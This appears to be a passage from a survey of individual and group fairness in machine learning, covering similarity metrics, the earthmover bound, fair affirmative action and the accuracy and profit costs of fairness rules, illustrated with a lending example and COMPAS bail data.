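Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the availability of a metric is one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Ideally, the metric would capture who is truly similar. Failing that, they want society's best approximation, which a regulator might impose or a civil rights organisation might propose, and which should be public and open to revision. They point out that lenders and colleges already use rough metrics, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test scores.

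Existing scores may reflect past discrimination, and *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) warns of this in credit scores. Suppose the lender's data understate the repayment probability of some people in group B, so that an applicant whose true probability is 0.7 appears at 0.5. That applicant should be at distance 0 from someone in group A at 0.7, but the metric puts them 0.2 apart. The lender can then give the applicant from B a chance of approval 20 percentage points lower, and an auditor using the same metric will find nothing wrong.

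Dwork and colleagues suggest that if unequal access to resources has held back one group, a regulator could adjust the metric to treat that group's strongest members as similar to the strongest members of the other group, whatever their recorded scores. Some college admissions offices do something like this when they add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. Another proposal is to use machine learning to set distances within the majority, and to have experts match each minority member with a comparable person in the majority. Both approaches require someone to decide how much disadvantage to correct for, since that amount can't be derived mathematically.

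### Learning the metric from human judgments

Asking experts for the distance between every pair of people would take far too long, and few people can give such distances as consistent numbers. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, relies mainly on an easier question: is this person closer to b or to c? The method works as follows:

1. Pick one person, r, as a reference point.
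2. Sort everyone else by distance from r, using only the easier question.
3. Ask for numerical distances from r at a few places in that order, and fill in the rest to within a chosen error.
4. Estimate the distance between any two people as the difference between their distances from r.

Sorting 200 people takes at most about 1,500 easy comparisons. By the triangle inequality, the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than the chosen error. Underestimating is safe because a classifier that meets the fairness constraint for smaller distances also meets it for the true ones. But the estimates can be much too small. Two people who are both 0.3 from r might be identical or 0.6 apart, and the method would estimate their distance as 0 in both cases. Ilvento therefore uses several reference people and takes the largest estimate for each pair.

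The main version of the method assumes an arbiter who has no explicit biases and whose answers are consistent and never change. Ilvento also gives a version that tolerates limited errors and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to judge. To extend the metric to new people, a learning algorithm must be able to predict from their features whether they are within a given distance of a reference person.

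Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, drop the numerical questions and allow for mistakes by the experts. They assume that experts answer easy comparisons more reliably than close ones. For example, if the squared distances to the two candidates differ by 1, the expert picks the nearer one 73% of the time. They also assume that the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance, which compares people on weighted combinations of their features. Their algorithm makes a rough estimate of the weights and improves it step by step. They prove that the estimated metric approaches the true one as the number of people and steps grows. In their experiments, a model trained to be fair under the estimated metric was about as fair under the true one.

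The theorem assumes answers to a fixed share of all possible comparisons, which is demanding. A group of 200 people has nearly 4 million such comparisons, so even 1% would mean about 39,000 answers.

Other methods ask for less detailed judgments:

- *Equally deserving pairs.* *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) asks experts only which people deserve similar treatment, and for only a small sample of the training data. It treats their answers as subjective and noisy. *FairExpand* (2025) also deals with similarity information that covers only some pairs, in data about networks of people.
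- *Comparable groups.* *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) can learn from hand-picked groups of similar people.
- *Past judgments.* *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) tested several algorithms on human judgments about the risk of reoffending. It suggests that reusing people's past judgments of single cases may be easier than collecting new comparisons.

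A regulator might also recognise an unfair decision without being able to put a number on how similar two people are. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018), the regulator flags violations as decisions are made, and the algorithm learns from the flags. If the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance, the number of violations grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) makes no assumption about the metric's form and proves a weaker result, that the share of decisions that are violations approaches zero. Both algorithms learn by making some unfair decisions, so people who apply early are more likely to be treated unfairly.

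### Guarantees for people outside the sample

The linear program guarantees fairness only for the people in it. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, show that perfect individual fairness on a training sample does not generally extend to the population. They construct a task for which a simple, accurate and perfectly fair classifier exists, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm required to be perfectly fair can find a classifier much more accurate than guessing.

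They therefore allow a small share of violations. If h(x) is a person's chance of the favourable outcome, a classifier is approximately fair when two people drawn at random satisfy:

Pr(|h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ) ≤ α

The number γ is a small extra difference in treatment, and α is the share of pairs that may exceed even that. This version does carry over from a large enough sample to the population, and Rothblum and Yona give efficient algorithms for learning linear and logistic models. Halving the margin of error on both α and γ requires 16 times as many examples. The learning algorithm also requires access to the whole metric.

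Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that approximate fairness does not protect single people or small groups. With α at 1%, the lender could violate the rule for 199 of its 19,900 pairs of applicants, which is enough to treat one applicant unfairly compared with every other applicant.

Kim and colleagues need only noisy distances from experts for a random sample of pairs, not the whole metric. They choose a large collection of comparison sets, each containing the pairs that some simple rule picks out. In every set, the average difference in treatment must not exceed the average distance plus a small tolerance. The number of distances required grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, however complicated the metric is, but each set must contain a reasonable share of the sampled pairs.

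The protection depends heavily on the choice of sets. If the only set compares everyone in group A with everyone in group B, a large average distance between the groups lets a lender treat qualified people in B worse than unqualified people in A. A richer collection would also include the set of pairs with one qualified person from each group. If such pairs are 0.02 apart on average and the tolerance is 0.03, then for at least half of them the difference in treatment is at most their distance plus 0.1. Like multicalibration, this approach protects only people whom the chosen rules can identify.

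### Testing and certifying trained models

Ben-David and colleagues regard a notion of fairness as individual if a small, fixed number of cases is enough to prove a violation. For example, an auditor could show that a classifier is unfair by pointing to a rejected student and a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades. Group rules don't have this property, because a gap in selection rates depends on everyone in the group.

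Proving that a classifier is fair is much harder. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes verification as a search for two similar individuals whose outcomes differ by more than a tolerance. A proof of fairness has to rule out every such pair, including those involving people who have never applied. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) avoids this computationally intensive search by building fairness into training. It starts from a neural network that is provably fair, then randomly alters the sensitive attributes in the training data in a way that provably adds no bias. Tests on six benchmark tasks agreed with the theory.

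Any test also depends on how close two people must be to count as similar. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) finds that most research has focused on improving the distance and left this tolerance vague, which makes evaluations inconsistent. In the lending example, an auditor who compares only applicants within 0.1 of each other would pass the lender's cutoff, because applicants that close have the same score, but one who compares applicants within 0.2 would fail it.

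Checking pairs doesn't directly show which person has a grievance. In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, Zhao and Ng (2026) instead score each person by the difference between the model's prediction for that person and the average of its predictions for similar people, weighted by similarity. Developers can penalise large scores during training. If every pair of neighbours satisfies the Lipschitz condition, all the scores must be small, but small scores don't guarantee that every pair does. For example, an applicant with a 50% chance of approval and two equally similar neighbours at 10% and 90% scores zero. Someone with no neighbours also scores zero, so Zhao and Ng report how many people have someone to compare them with. A person's score can change when the comparison population changes, even if the prediction does not.

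### Objections to individual fairness as a theory

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that individual fairness, which requires treating similar people similarly, cannot be a definition of fairness because a college that rejects everyone would satisfy it. In another of Fleisher's examples, the makers of a reoffending score raise everyone's score by the same amount for no reason. One reply is that these decisions are unjust or bad but not unfair. Fleisher finds this unconvincing, because a rejected student could reasonably complain that the college was unfair. Self-interest discourages some such decisions, since a lender that refuses everyone earns nothing. It is a weaker deterrent where harsh decisions do little harm to the decision maker, as may be the case with risk scores.

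Ben-David and colleagues add that the definition can show that two people were treated too differently, but not which of them was harmed, which a legal claim must establish. They want fairness rules to state which outcomes are better. This is easy for loans but harder when people want different things.

Sharp cutoffs sometimes seem fair. Johnson and Jordan (2018), cited by Fleisher, point out that strictly requiring like cases to be treated alike would forbid a minimum driving age. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) raises the concern that people may deserve to be assessed as unique individuals, which an individually fair model doesn't do because it still generalises from others with the same features. This is a reasonable criticism of the name "individual fairness", but it applies to any decision based on statistics.

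Fleisher also argues that for some tasks no accurate metric can exist. Suppose an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then raises her SAT score by 20 points, and the committee still can't choose. If being unable to choose means the two are equally far from an ideal applicant, then Bridget is as far from the ideal as Claire was before and as Claire is now. Claire's distance would then be unchanged, which contradicts the fact that her higher score moved her closer. Fleisher considers replacing distances with a partial ranking, but notes that it would put weaker limits on treatment.

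The argument seems to weaken the idea of ranking applicants by merit more than it weakens the metric. Bridget and Claire can be at different distances from the ideal applicant without either being the better choice, and Dwork and colleagues themselves note that a distance based on several attributes has no clear interpretation as a measure of quality. A cautious regulator could also ignore a 20-point SAT difference, since understating the distance between applicants is safe.

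A more serious objection is that choosing a metric requires first deciding what is fair, which is the question the theory is meant to settle. Fleisher compares two colleges. One uses a model that favours white applicants, who are more likely to succeed because the college and the job market are racist. The other practises affirmative action and treats a Black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each college can satisfy individual fairness with a suitable metric, so distinguishing them requires a prior moral judgment. Fleisher accepts that a metric could still be useful for collecting such judgments and applying them consistently. This role is smaller than defining fairness but still valuable, because critics can see from a public metric exactly what they disagree with.

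Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that machine learning can't supply the missing metric. An algorithm that sets the metric might itself be unfair, and testing it for individual fairness would require another metric. Several equally accurate algorithms may also produce very different metrics, with no principled way to choose among them. Eva instead proposes a group rule called base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The lender's calibrated score already meets this rule. But the lender could swap the scores of a strong and a weak applicant in group B without changing the group's average. Eva replies that other group rules would detect many such swaps. That is true, but they could easily miss a single swap, and the person affected would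 have no remedy.

Using human arbiters avoids Eva's regress but brings in human prejudice. Averaging many people's answers removes random errors, but Fleisher points out that it doesn't remove a bias most of them share. Olson and colleagues' proof doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that the experts' mistakes depend only on how dissimilar the people being compared are. Fleisher recommends also checking individually fair systems against group statistics, since these can reveal biases that show up only across many decisions.

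## When group parity and individual fairness conflict

Fleisher recommends checking individually fair systems against group statistics. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest gap such a system can produce between two groups depends on the earthmover distance between them. This is the smallest average distance, as measured by the similarity metric, that the members of one group would have to move to make their group look exactly like the other.

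In the lending example, the distance between two people is the difference in their repayment probabilities. Group A has 20 more people than group B at 0.9 and 10 more at 0.7, while B has 10 more at 0.5 and 20 more at 0.3. One way to make A's distribution match B's is to move 20 people from 0.9 to 0.3 and 10 people from 0.7 to 0.5. The total distance is 20 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.2 = 14, an average of 0.14 across A's 100 members. No other way has a smaller total, because A's average repayment probability is 0.14 higher than B's and any set of moves has to close that difference.

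In symbols, let A(x) and B(y) be the shares of each group at points x and y, and let h(x, y) be the share that a plan moves from x to y. The earthmover distance is:

d_EM(A, B) = min Σ h(x, y) d(x, y)

The minimum is over all plans that move exactly A(x) out of each x and exactly B(y) into each y.

The theorem applies when no two people are more than 1 apart and differences in treatment are measured by total variation distance. The largest gap in selection rates that an individually fair classifier can produce then equals the earthmover distance. An individually fair lender in the example can therefore have a gap of at most 14 percentage points, compared with 30 under the original cutoff. The individually fair approval chances in the previous section (1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4) reach this limit, since they give selection rates of 80% in A and 66% in B.

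### Why the theorem holds

A plan pairs the members of A with members of B, and individual fairness limits the difference in each pair's chances to the distance between them. The gap between the groups' average chances therefore can't be larger than the average distance under any plan, including the one with the smallest average distance.

To show that some fair classifier reaches the limit, Dwork and colleagues write the search for the largest gap as a linear program. If m(x) is the chance of approval at x, the program maximises Σ A(x)m(x) − Σ B(x)m(x), subject to m(x) − m(y) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one unknown for each constraint in the original. When the original maximises, the dual minimises, and the two reach the same value. Here the dual has one unknown h(x, y) for each pair of people, and it is exactly the problem of finding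 the plan that moves A onto B with the smallest average distance.

The chances must also lie between 0 and 1, which is why the theorem caps distances at 1. Without the cap, two groups could be a distance of 3 apart, but no gap in selection rates can be larger than 1. Lowering everyone's chance by the same amount doesn't change the gap, so the lowest chance can be set to 0. With the cap, nobody is more than 1 away from the person with the lowest chance, so nobody's chance exceeds 1.

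The limit depends on the scale of the metric. Multiplying every distance by five made the lender's original cutoff individually fair. With the results capped at 1, that change would raise the earthmover distance to 0.30, equal to the gap that the cutoff produces. If the regulator instead used the stricter ratio measure of treatment, the earthmover distance would still be an upper limit, but Dwork and colleagues leave open how large the gap could get.

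### Imposing parity on groups that differ

When the earthmover distance between two groups is small, individual fairness guarantees something close to parity. A large distance allows a gap but doesn't require one, since a lender that approves everyone has no gap. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) concludes that the two kinds of fairness can't both hold when groups have very different features. That is too strong for classifiers in general, but nearly right for those that try to tell people apart.

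The lender could reach parity at a 40% selection rate by approving the 40 highest-scoring people in each group. It would then refuse all 30 applicants in A with a score of 0.7 and approve all 20 applicants in B with the same score. These applicants are at distance 0, yet their chances of approval differ by 1, which is the largest possible violation of individual fairness.

If the lender has to satisfy both rules exactly, people with the same score must have the same chance in both groups. Using m(0.9) for the chance at a score of 0.9, and so on, equal selection rates then require:

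20 × [m(0.9) − m(0.3)] + 10 × [m(0.7) − m(0.5)] = 0

If a better score never lowers an applicant's chance of approval, neither bracket can be negative, so both must be zero and everyone has the same chance. All other solutions favour some weaker applicants over stronger ones. For example, the lender could approve everyone at 0.9 and 0.5, 80% of those at 0.7 and 90% of those at 0.3. The classifier would select 93% of each group and be individually fair, but an applicant at 0.7 could reasonably object that people at 0.5 did better.

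Dwork and colleagues describe a similar collapse in advertising, but they also show what can go wrong without parity. Suppose a minority makes up 100 of 1,000 people, and the metric divides everyone into a low-credit cluster and a high-credit cluster that are far apart. The low-credit cluster contains 90 people from the minority and 90 from the majority. Showing better loan terms to the high-credit cluster seems reasonable, but a lender that wanted to avoid the minority could show the low-credit cluster a hostile message. The message would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, even though the lender treated similar people alike. Individual fairness offers little protection against this when the metric places the groups far apart.

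*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* reports an experiment by Zhou that also shows the conflict. Zhou used a method designed for group parity to repair the Adult dataset, which contains US census records on income, and individual fairness fell.

### A quota between equally able groups

A fixed quota can conflict with individual fairness even when the groups are equally able. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, a college with 100 places has 50 candidates in group A and 250 in group B. Each candidate in A has five counterparts in B at distance 0. The college must give at least half its places to A, perhaps because only members of A can pay full tuition and the college has to cover its costs.

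All 50 candidates in A therefore get in. The 250 candidates in B compete for the other 50 places, so their average chance is 0.2, and at least one of them has a chance of 0.2 or less. That person has an exact match in A whose chance is 1. Their chances differ by at least 0.8 even though they are equally able, and no selection method that keeps the quota can avoid this.

Dwork and Ilvento mention demographic parity as a legal reason for such a constraint, but this quota does not give the groups equal selection rates. Parity in that sense would give everyone a one-in-three chance, with about 17 places going to A and 83 to B. The groups have the same distribution of ability, so the earthmover distance between them is 0 and parity would be individually fair. The conflict arises because the quota is three times A's share of the candidates.

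### Fair affirmative action

When groups do differ, a decision maker that wants parity has to give up some individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues propose a method that they call fair affirmative action, which keeps individual fairness within each group and relaxes it between groups. With B as the group to be helped, it works as follows:

1. Match each member of B with members of A at random, using probabilities that spread B evenly over the whole of A. Choose the probabilities that make the average distance between partners as small as possible, but give similar members of B similar probabilities.
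2. Add the expected losses on each member of B to those on the matched members of A, so that decisions about A take both groups into account.
3. Solve the linear program from the previous section for A alone, using the combined losses.
4. Treat each member of B like a partner drawn at random from A, using the probabilities from step 1.

In the lending example, an applicant in B with a 0.3 chance of repaying is matched with someone in A at 0.9 with probability 14%, at 0.7 with probability 31%, at 0.5 with probability 28% and at 0.3 with probability 27%. Working through all the steps gives these approval chances:

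| Repayment probability | Chance in A | Chance in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 66% |

Both groups now have a selection rate of 80%, and the Lipschitz condition holds within each group. It fails between the groups, most severely at 0.3, where an applicant in B is 26 percentage points more likely to be selected than one in A. The strongest applicants in B do slightly worse than equally strong applicants in A because step 1 requires similar members of B to have similar partners, which prevents the method from matching B's best applicants only with A's best.

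Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on the average violation of individual fairness between the two groups. For each member of B, the violation is the largest amount by which the difference in treatment from anyone in A exceeds the distance between the two people. The average violation across B is at most the average distance between partners in step 1. In the example, the average violation is 0.16 and the limit is 0.18.

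One reason to relax the comparisons between groups is that the metric may be less reliable between groups than within them. It would be simpler to drop those comparisons altogether and add parity to the linear program, but the lender could then deliberately pick B's weakest applicants, the self-fulfilling prophecy described earlier. Matching guards against this by tying each member of B to people in A who are as close as possible. A regulator can also skip step 2 so that the lender has no say over how B is treated. Dwork and colleagues leave overlapping protected groups as an open problem.

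### Later results on compatibility

Xu and Strohmer studied parity for scores, where the goal is to give each group the same distribution of scores while changing the scores as little as possible. In their college example, the best method pairs the man and the woman at each percentile of their own groups and gives both the average of their predicted grades. If the man's prediction is always 0.4 grade points higher, every man loses 0.2 points and every woman gains 0.2. A man and a woman who both had a prediction of 3.2 now have 3.0 and 3.4.

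These two students started at distance 0, so the difference violates the Lipschitz condition for every constant. Xu and Strohmer prove that this happens whenever the original scores violate parity and the adjustment is defined for every score in every group. A partial adjustment towards parity causes the same problem. Adding noise with the same distribution to both students' scores doesn't help, because the distributions of their final scores still differ.

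Parity can be compatible with a looser rule, which requires people whose original scores are within ε of each other to end up within δ. If the adjustment moves nobody's score by more than (δ − ε)/2, the gap between two people grows by at most δ − ε, so those who start within ε end up within δ. For example, if students within 0.1 points must end up within 0.3, each score can move by 0.1. Full parity in the college example requires moves of 0.2, so the college can remove half the gap without breaking the rule. The looser rule makes this possible by allowing equally qualified students to receive different predictions, which the Lipschitz condition was meant to prevent.

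More recent work has mostly looked for compromises. Zuo and Khalili extend their randomised cutoffs by using a separate classifier for each group to equalise selection rates. They note that requiring exact parity can leave the problem with no solution, so they let the designer set how closely the rates must match. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) review methods that pursue both goals, which they describe as often mathematically incompatible. They also find that individual fairness is still much less common in deployed systems than group fairness, largely because similarity is hard to specify.

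### Whether the conflict is one of principle

Xu and Strohmer point out that their parity method also treats similar people similarly, if "similar" means having the same rank within one's own group. Whether similarity should be judged by that rank or by the scores themselves depends on why the groups' scores differ.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision maker cares about, such as a student's potential, from the available measurements, such as test scores. They compare two assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements reflect the qualities accurately. Under "we're all equal", the groups have essentially the same qualities, and any difference in the measurements comes from bias. Friedler and colleagues cite evidence that some verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions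 test, work differently for African American students, which would make the scores a distorted measure of ability.

Friedler and colleagues prove that treating people with similar measurements similarly is fair if the measurements are accurate, and that giving groups similar outcomes is non-discriminatory if the groups are equal. Each method does harm when its assumption is false. If the lender's scores are right, parity makes the lender refuse stronger applicants in A in favour of weaker ones in B. If the scores understate B's ability, an individually fair lender treats B's applicants as less able than they are. Friedler and colleagues interpret the earthmover theorem as a special case in which both assumptions hold, because the metric is accurate and the groups are close together.

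In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Reuben Binns argues that individual fairness doesn't require assuming that measurements are accurate. A college that blames adversity for one group's lower SAT scores can adjust its metric to compensate, as in Fleisher's affirmative action example. The adjusted metric serves much the same purpose as parity. If the college attributes the difference to personal choices, it can use the raw scores as its metric or require equal calibration, a group rule that accepts different base rates. For Binns, the real conflict is between beliefs about the cause of the disparity, and either belief can support a group rule or an individual one.

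This is a good reason not to assume that people who care about injustice should favour parity and people who care about merit should favour individual fairness. But the mathematical conflict remains, because the earthmover theorem applies to whatever metric the decision maker adopts. Adding 0.14 to every score in B would equalise the groups' averages, but the earthmover distance would still be 0.084, because the scores are spread differently within each group. To bring the distance to zero, the regulator would have to treat people at the same rank in each group as identical, which would build parity into the metric.

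Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, take this approach further. They define a fictitious world in which attributes such as race and gender have no effect on the outcome, directly or through other features. Groups have equal base rates in that world, so the main group rules can all hold together. People count as equal if they would be equal there. They altered real data to approximate such a world and tested the method on simulated data and US mortgage records. On the altered data, models satisfied several group rules without losing accuracy. They acknowledge that someone must first decide who counts as equal. Their strict version treats the whole difference in base rates as unjust, but another allows for some legitimate causes.

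Fleisher saw that similarity metrics require someone to decide first who counts as equal, a problem that *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) and *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) had already raised. Binns accepts that people can dispute the assumptions and also question a decision maker's right to choose them. A rejected applicant from A who objects to an adjusted metric is therefore objecting to a moral and factual judgment, and the lender can't answer by showing that it followed the metric correctly.

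"We're all equal" also covers two situations that differ greatly for a lender. B's records may understate its members' ability to repay, in which case moving towards parity corrects a mistake and may increase profit. Or the records may be accurate because past injustice has left B's members less able to repay. Parity may still be justified then, but more of the new loans will default, and someone has to cover the losses.

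## What fairness costs in accuracy and profit

A fairness rule limits the decisions a lender may make, so it can never raise the maximum profit or accuracy the lender could achieve with the same applicants and information. It can lower that maximum, by an amount that depends on the rule, the applicants and whether the lender measures profit or accuracy. These losses fall on one decision maker acting alone. Combining fair classifiers can cause people to lose further favourable outcomes, and firms that share an algorithm can lower welfare across a market.

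### One cutoff or two

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out which decisions are best with and without a fairness rule. They studied judges who decide whether to detain defendants before trial, but the mathematics is the same for loans. Let d(x) be the chance that an applicant with features x gets a loan, let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise, and let c be a constant between 0 and 1 that represents the cost of making a loan. The utility of a decision rule is:

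u(d, c) = E[Y d(X)] − c E[d(X)] = E[d(X)(p(X) − c)]

In the lending example, E is the average over all applicants and p(X) is the probability of repayment. With c = 0.6, the formula gives the average profit per applicant. In the bail setting, Y = 1 means the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, d(x) is the chance of detention, and c is the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented.

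Each applicant adds d(x)(p(x) − c) to the total, regardless of the decisions about other applicants. This amount doesn't depend on group membership, so the best rule uses the same cutoff, c, for everyone, as in the lending example.

Under demographic parity, the lender must approve the same share r of each group. If it approves one applicant and refuses a more reliable one from the same group, swapping them raises profit without changing the group's selection rate. The lender therefore does best by approving the most reliable applicants in each group, which amounts to setting a separate cutoff for each. It then raises r as long as the extra loans make money on balance. At the most profitable r, the average of the two cutoffs, weighted by group size, equals c. In the lending example, the cutoffs are 0.7 for group A and 0.5 for group B, and their average is 0.6.

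Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule with equal false positive rates also has a separate cutoff for each group. Suppose a court detains some low-risk defendants and releases higher-risk ones from the same group. Most of the low-risk defendants would not have offended, so releasing them lowers the false positive rate a lot. The court can then detain a larger number of higher-risk defendants before the rate returns to its old level, which prevents more crime.

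These results can hold even when two groups have the same average risk. If one group has more people at the extremes, a high cutoff will still select more people from that group. A court or lender that wants equal rates will usually have to use different cutoffs for the groups, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider a drawback in itself. They argue that a single cutoff satisfies an important idea of equality, and that US courts would probably apply their strictest standard of review to cutoffs that differ by race.

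### The price of each rule in the lending example

The table shows the most that the lender can earn under each rule.

| Rule | Profit | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 23 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | 20.6 | 2.4 |
| Demographic parity | 20 | 3 |
| Individual fairness | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| Fair affirmative action | 11.2 | 11.8 |
| Parity and individual fairness, both exact | 6 | 17 |

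Individual fairness costs nearly three times as much as parity because the lender has to give weak applicants a substantial chance of a loan. The 60 applicants with a 0.9 chance of repaying bring in 18, and the 50 at 0.7 bring in 4. The 50 at 0.5 lose 3, and the 40 at 0.3 lose 4.8. The cost depends heavily on the scale of the similarity metric. If a regulator doubled every distance, the lender could earn 20, the same as under parity, and at five times the original distances the rule would cost nothing.

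The profit of 6 under both rules comes from approving everyone. The odd rule from the previous section, which favours people at 0.5 over people at 0.7, would earn 6.2. Fair affirmative action, which applies individual fairness only within each group, recovers about 5 of the 17 in lost profit.

The price of parity is the same at any common selection rate from 40% to 70%, because the lender earns 20 throughout that range. Each one-point increase adds one applicant from A at 0.7, who brings in 0.1, and one from B at 0.5, who loses the lender 0.1. The lender therefore has no financial reason to prefer one rate in the range over another, but the choice matters to applicants because it determines how many of them get loans.

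| | No rule | 40% each | 55% each | 70% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to A | 70 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Loans to B | 40 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Expected number repaid | 89 | 68 | 86 | 104 |
| Expected number in default | 21 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Profit | 23 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At 40%, the lender refuses 30 people in A it would otherwise have approved, about 21 of whom would have repaid, and nobody in B gains a loan. At 70%, nobody in A loses a loan, and 30 more people in B get loans, of whom about 15 will default. A regulator that requires only equal rates lets the lender choose between these outcomes.

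The exact tie comes from the round numbers and equal group sizes in the example. If group A were twice as large, with the same mix of applicants, refusing 30% of it would cost 6, while lending to another 30% of B would still cost 3. The lender would then prefer the 70% rate. If B were the larger group, the lender would prefer the 40% rate, and parity would bring B no extra loans. Equal opportunity has the same problem here, because the cheapest way to achieve it is to refuse about 24 of the 30 people in A at 0.7.

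### An early estimate from bail decisions

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the downsides of fairness rules using ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, the data behind the COMPAS dispute. Their sample was 3,377 Black and white defendants whom COMPAS had scored within 30 days of arrest, and who had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent at least two years outside a correctional facility without such an arrest. They trained a model to predict violent rearrest from everything in the data except race, and it ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did.

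For each rule, they then looked for the cutoffs that prevented the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS labelled medium or high risk. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, each time training the model on 70% of defendants and measuring the results on the rest.

| Rule | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom a single cutoff would release |
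|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The single cutoff detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The 9% increase is relative to the violent crime that released defendants would commit under the single cutoff, so the number of extra crimes depends on how common such crime is. The estimate also comes from a simulation in which the court must detain exactly 30% of people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a court could instead detain fewer people from every group, collect better data, or replace jail with community supervision, which would make mistakes less harmful.

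Corbett-Davies and colleagues measure crime by arrests, which is open to question because police arrest some people more readily than others for the same conduct. They chose violent crime partly for this reason, citing evidence that the racial distribution of arrests for violent offences matches what victims report. Their estimate is therefore more credible than one based on drug arrests would be, but it comes from only one county.

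### The fairness-accuracy frontier

A decision maker can choose a compromise between exact parity and no rule. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, describe the options with a Pareto front, or frontier. This is the set of achievable pairs of accuracy and selection-rate gap in which neither measure can be improved without worsening the other.

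If we measure profit instead of accuracy, the frontier in the lending example is a straight line from a profit of 23 at a gap of 30 percentage points to a profit of 20 at no gap. Each point removed from the gap costs 0.1. To meet only the four-fifths ratio, the lender could raise B's selection rate from 40% to 56% at a cost of 1.6, or lower A's rate from 70% to 50% at a cost of 2. The ratio therefore gives this lender a reason to lend more to B rather than less to A, which exact parity does not.

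The frontier looks different if the lender measures accuracy instead of profit. With its original cutoff, the lender classifies 71% of applicants correctly on average. At a common selection rate of 70%, it still classifies 71% correctly, because approving a person with a 0.5 chance of repaying is as likely to be right as rejecting them. At a common rate of 40%, accuracy falls to 65%. So two policies with the same profit can have quite different accuracy, and a policy that doesn't reduce accuracy can still reduce profit. Most research on the frontier measures accuracy, so a finding of "no trade-off" may not apply to a lender's profit.

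For accuracy, the best cutoff without a fairness rule is 1/2. Under parity, the best cutoffs are:

1/2 + t/(2p₁) for the group with the higher selection rate

1/2 − t/(2p₀) for the other group

p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of the population, and t grows as the permitted gap shrinks. The smaller group's cutoff moves further because approving one more percentage point of a small group involves fewer people and so adds fewer mistakes.

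Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use these formulas to estimate the best frontier that any classifier could achieve. Their method needs only each person's group and soft label, which is the probability that the person has the predicted property. It works as follows:

1. Split the people into two samples.
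2. Choose a value of t and calculate the cutoffs from the group shares in one sample.
3. Apply the cutoffs to the other sample, and add up the expected errors and the gap in selection rates. A person with a soft label of 0.7 counts as 0.3 of an error if approved and 0.7 of an error if refused.
4. Adjust t by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values, until the gap is close to the target. Repeat for other gaps.

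Sharma and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, on images that many people had labelled, and on the Adult census data. In each case, its estimated error was lower than that of three leading fair-classification algorithms at the same gap. A fourth method gave even lower figures, but they explain that it calculates a bound that may be lower than any classifier can achieve. Some of the algorithms made more errors than the best unconstrained classifier even when the fairness constraint was too loose to matter, so that part of their lost accuracy is due to the algorithm rather than to fairness.

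The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the soft labels. Sharma and colleagues assume exact probabilities in their guarantees, but for the Adult data they used the output of an ordinary logistic regression model. Better features would also shift the frontier, since they would change the probabilities.

Sakata and Fukuchi study how to change the trade-off between fairness and accuracy after training a model. Adjusting cutoffs takes little computation, but they find that it often loses more accuracy than retraining with a different fairness setting. They prove that relaxing the rule gains accuracy only from people whose scores lie between the old and new cutoffs. Their method therefore trains the model to place people near the boundary that exact parity would require. In their experiments, it matched or beat methods that need retraining for every setting. Cruz and Hardt found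 that adjusting an accurate model was enough, but their result concerned equal error rates, so both findings can be right.

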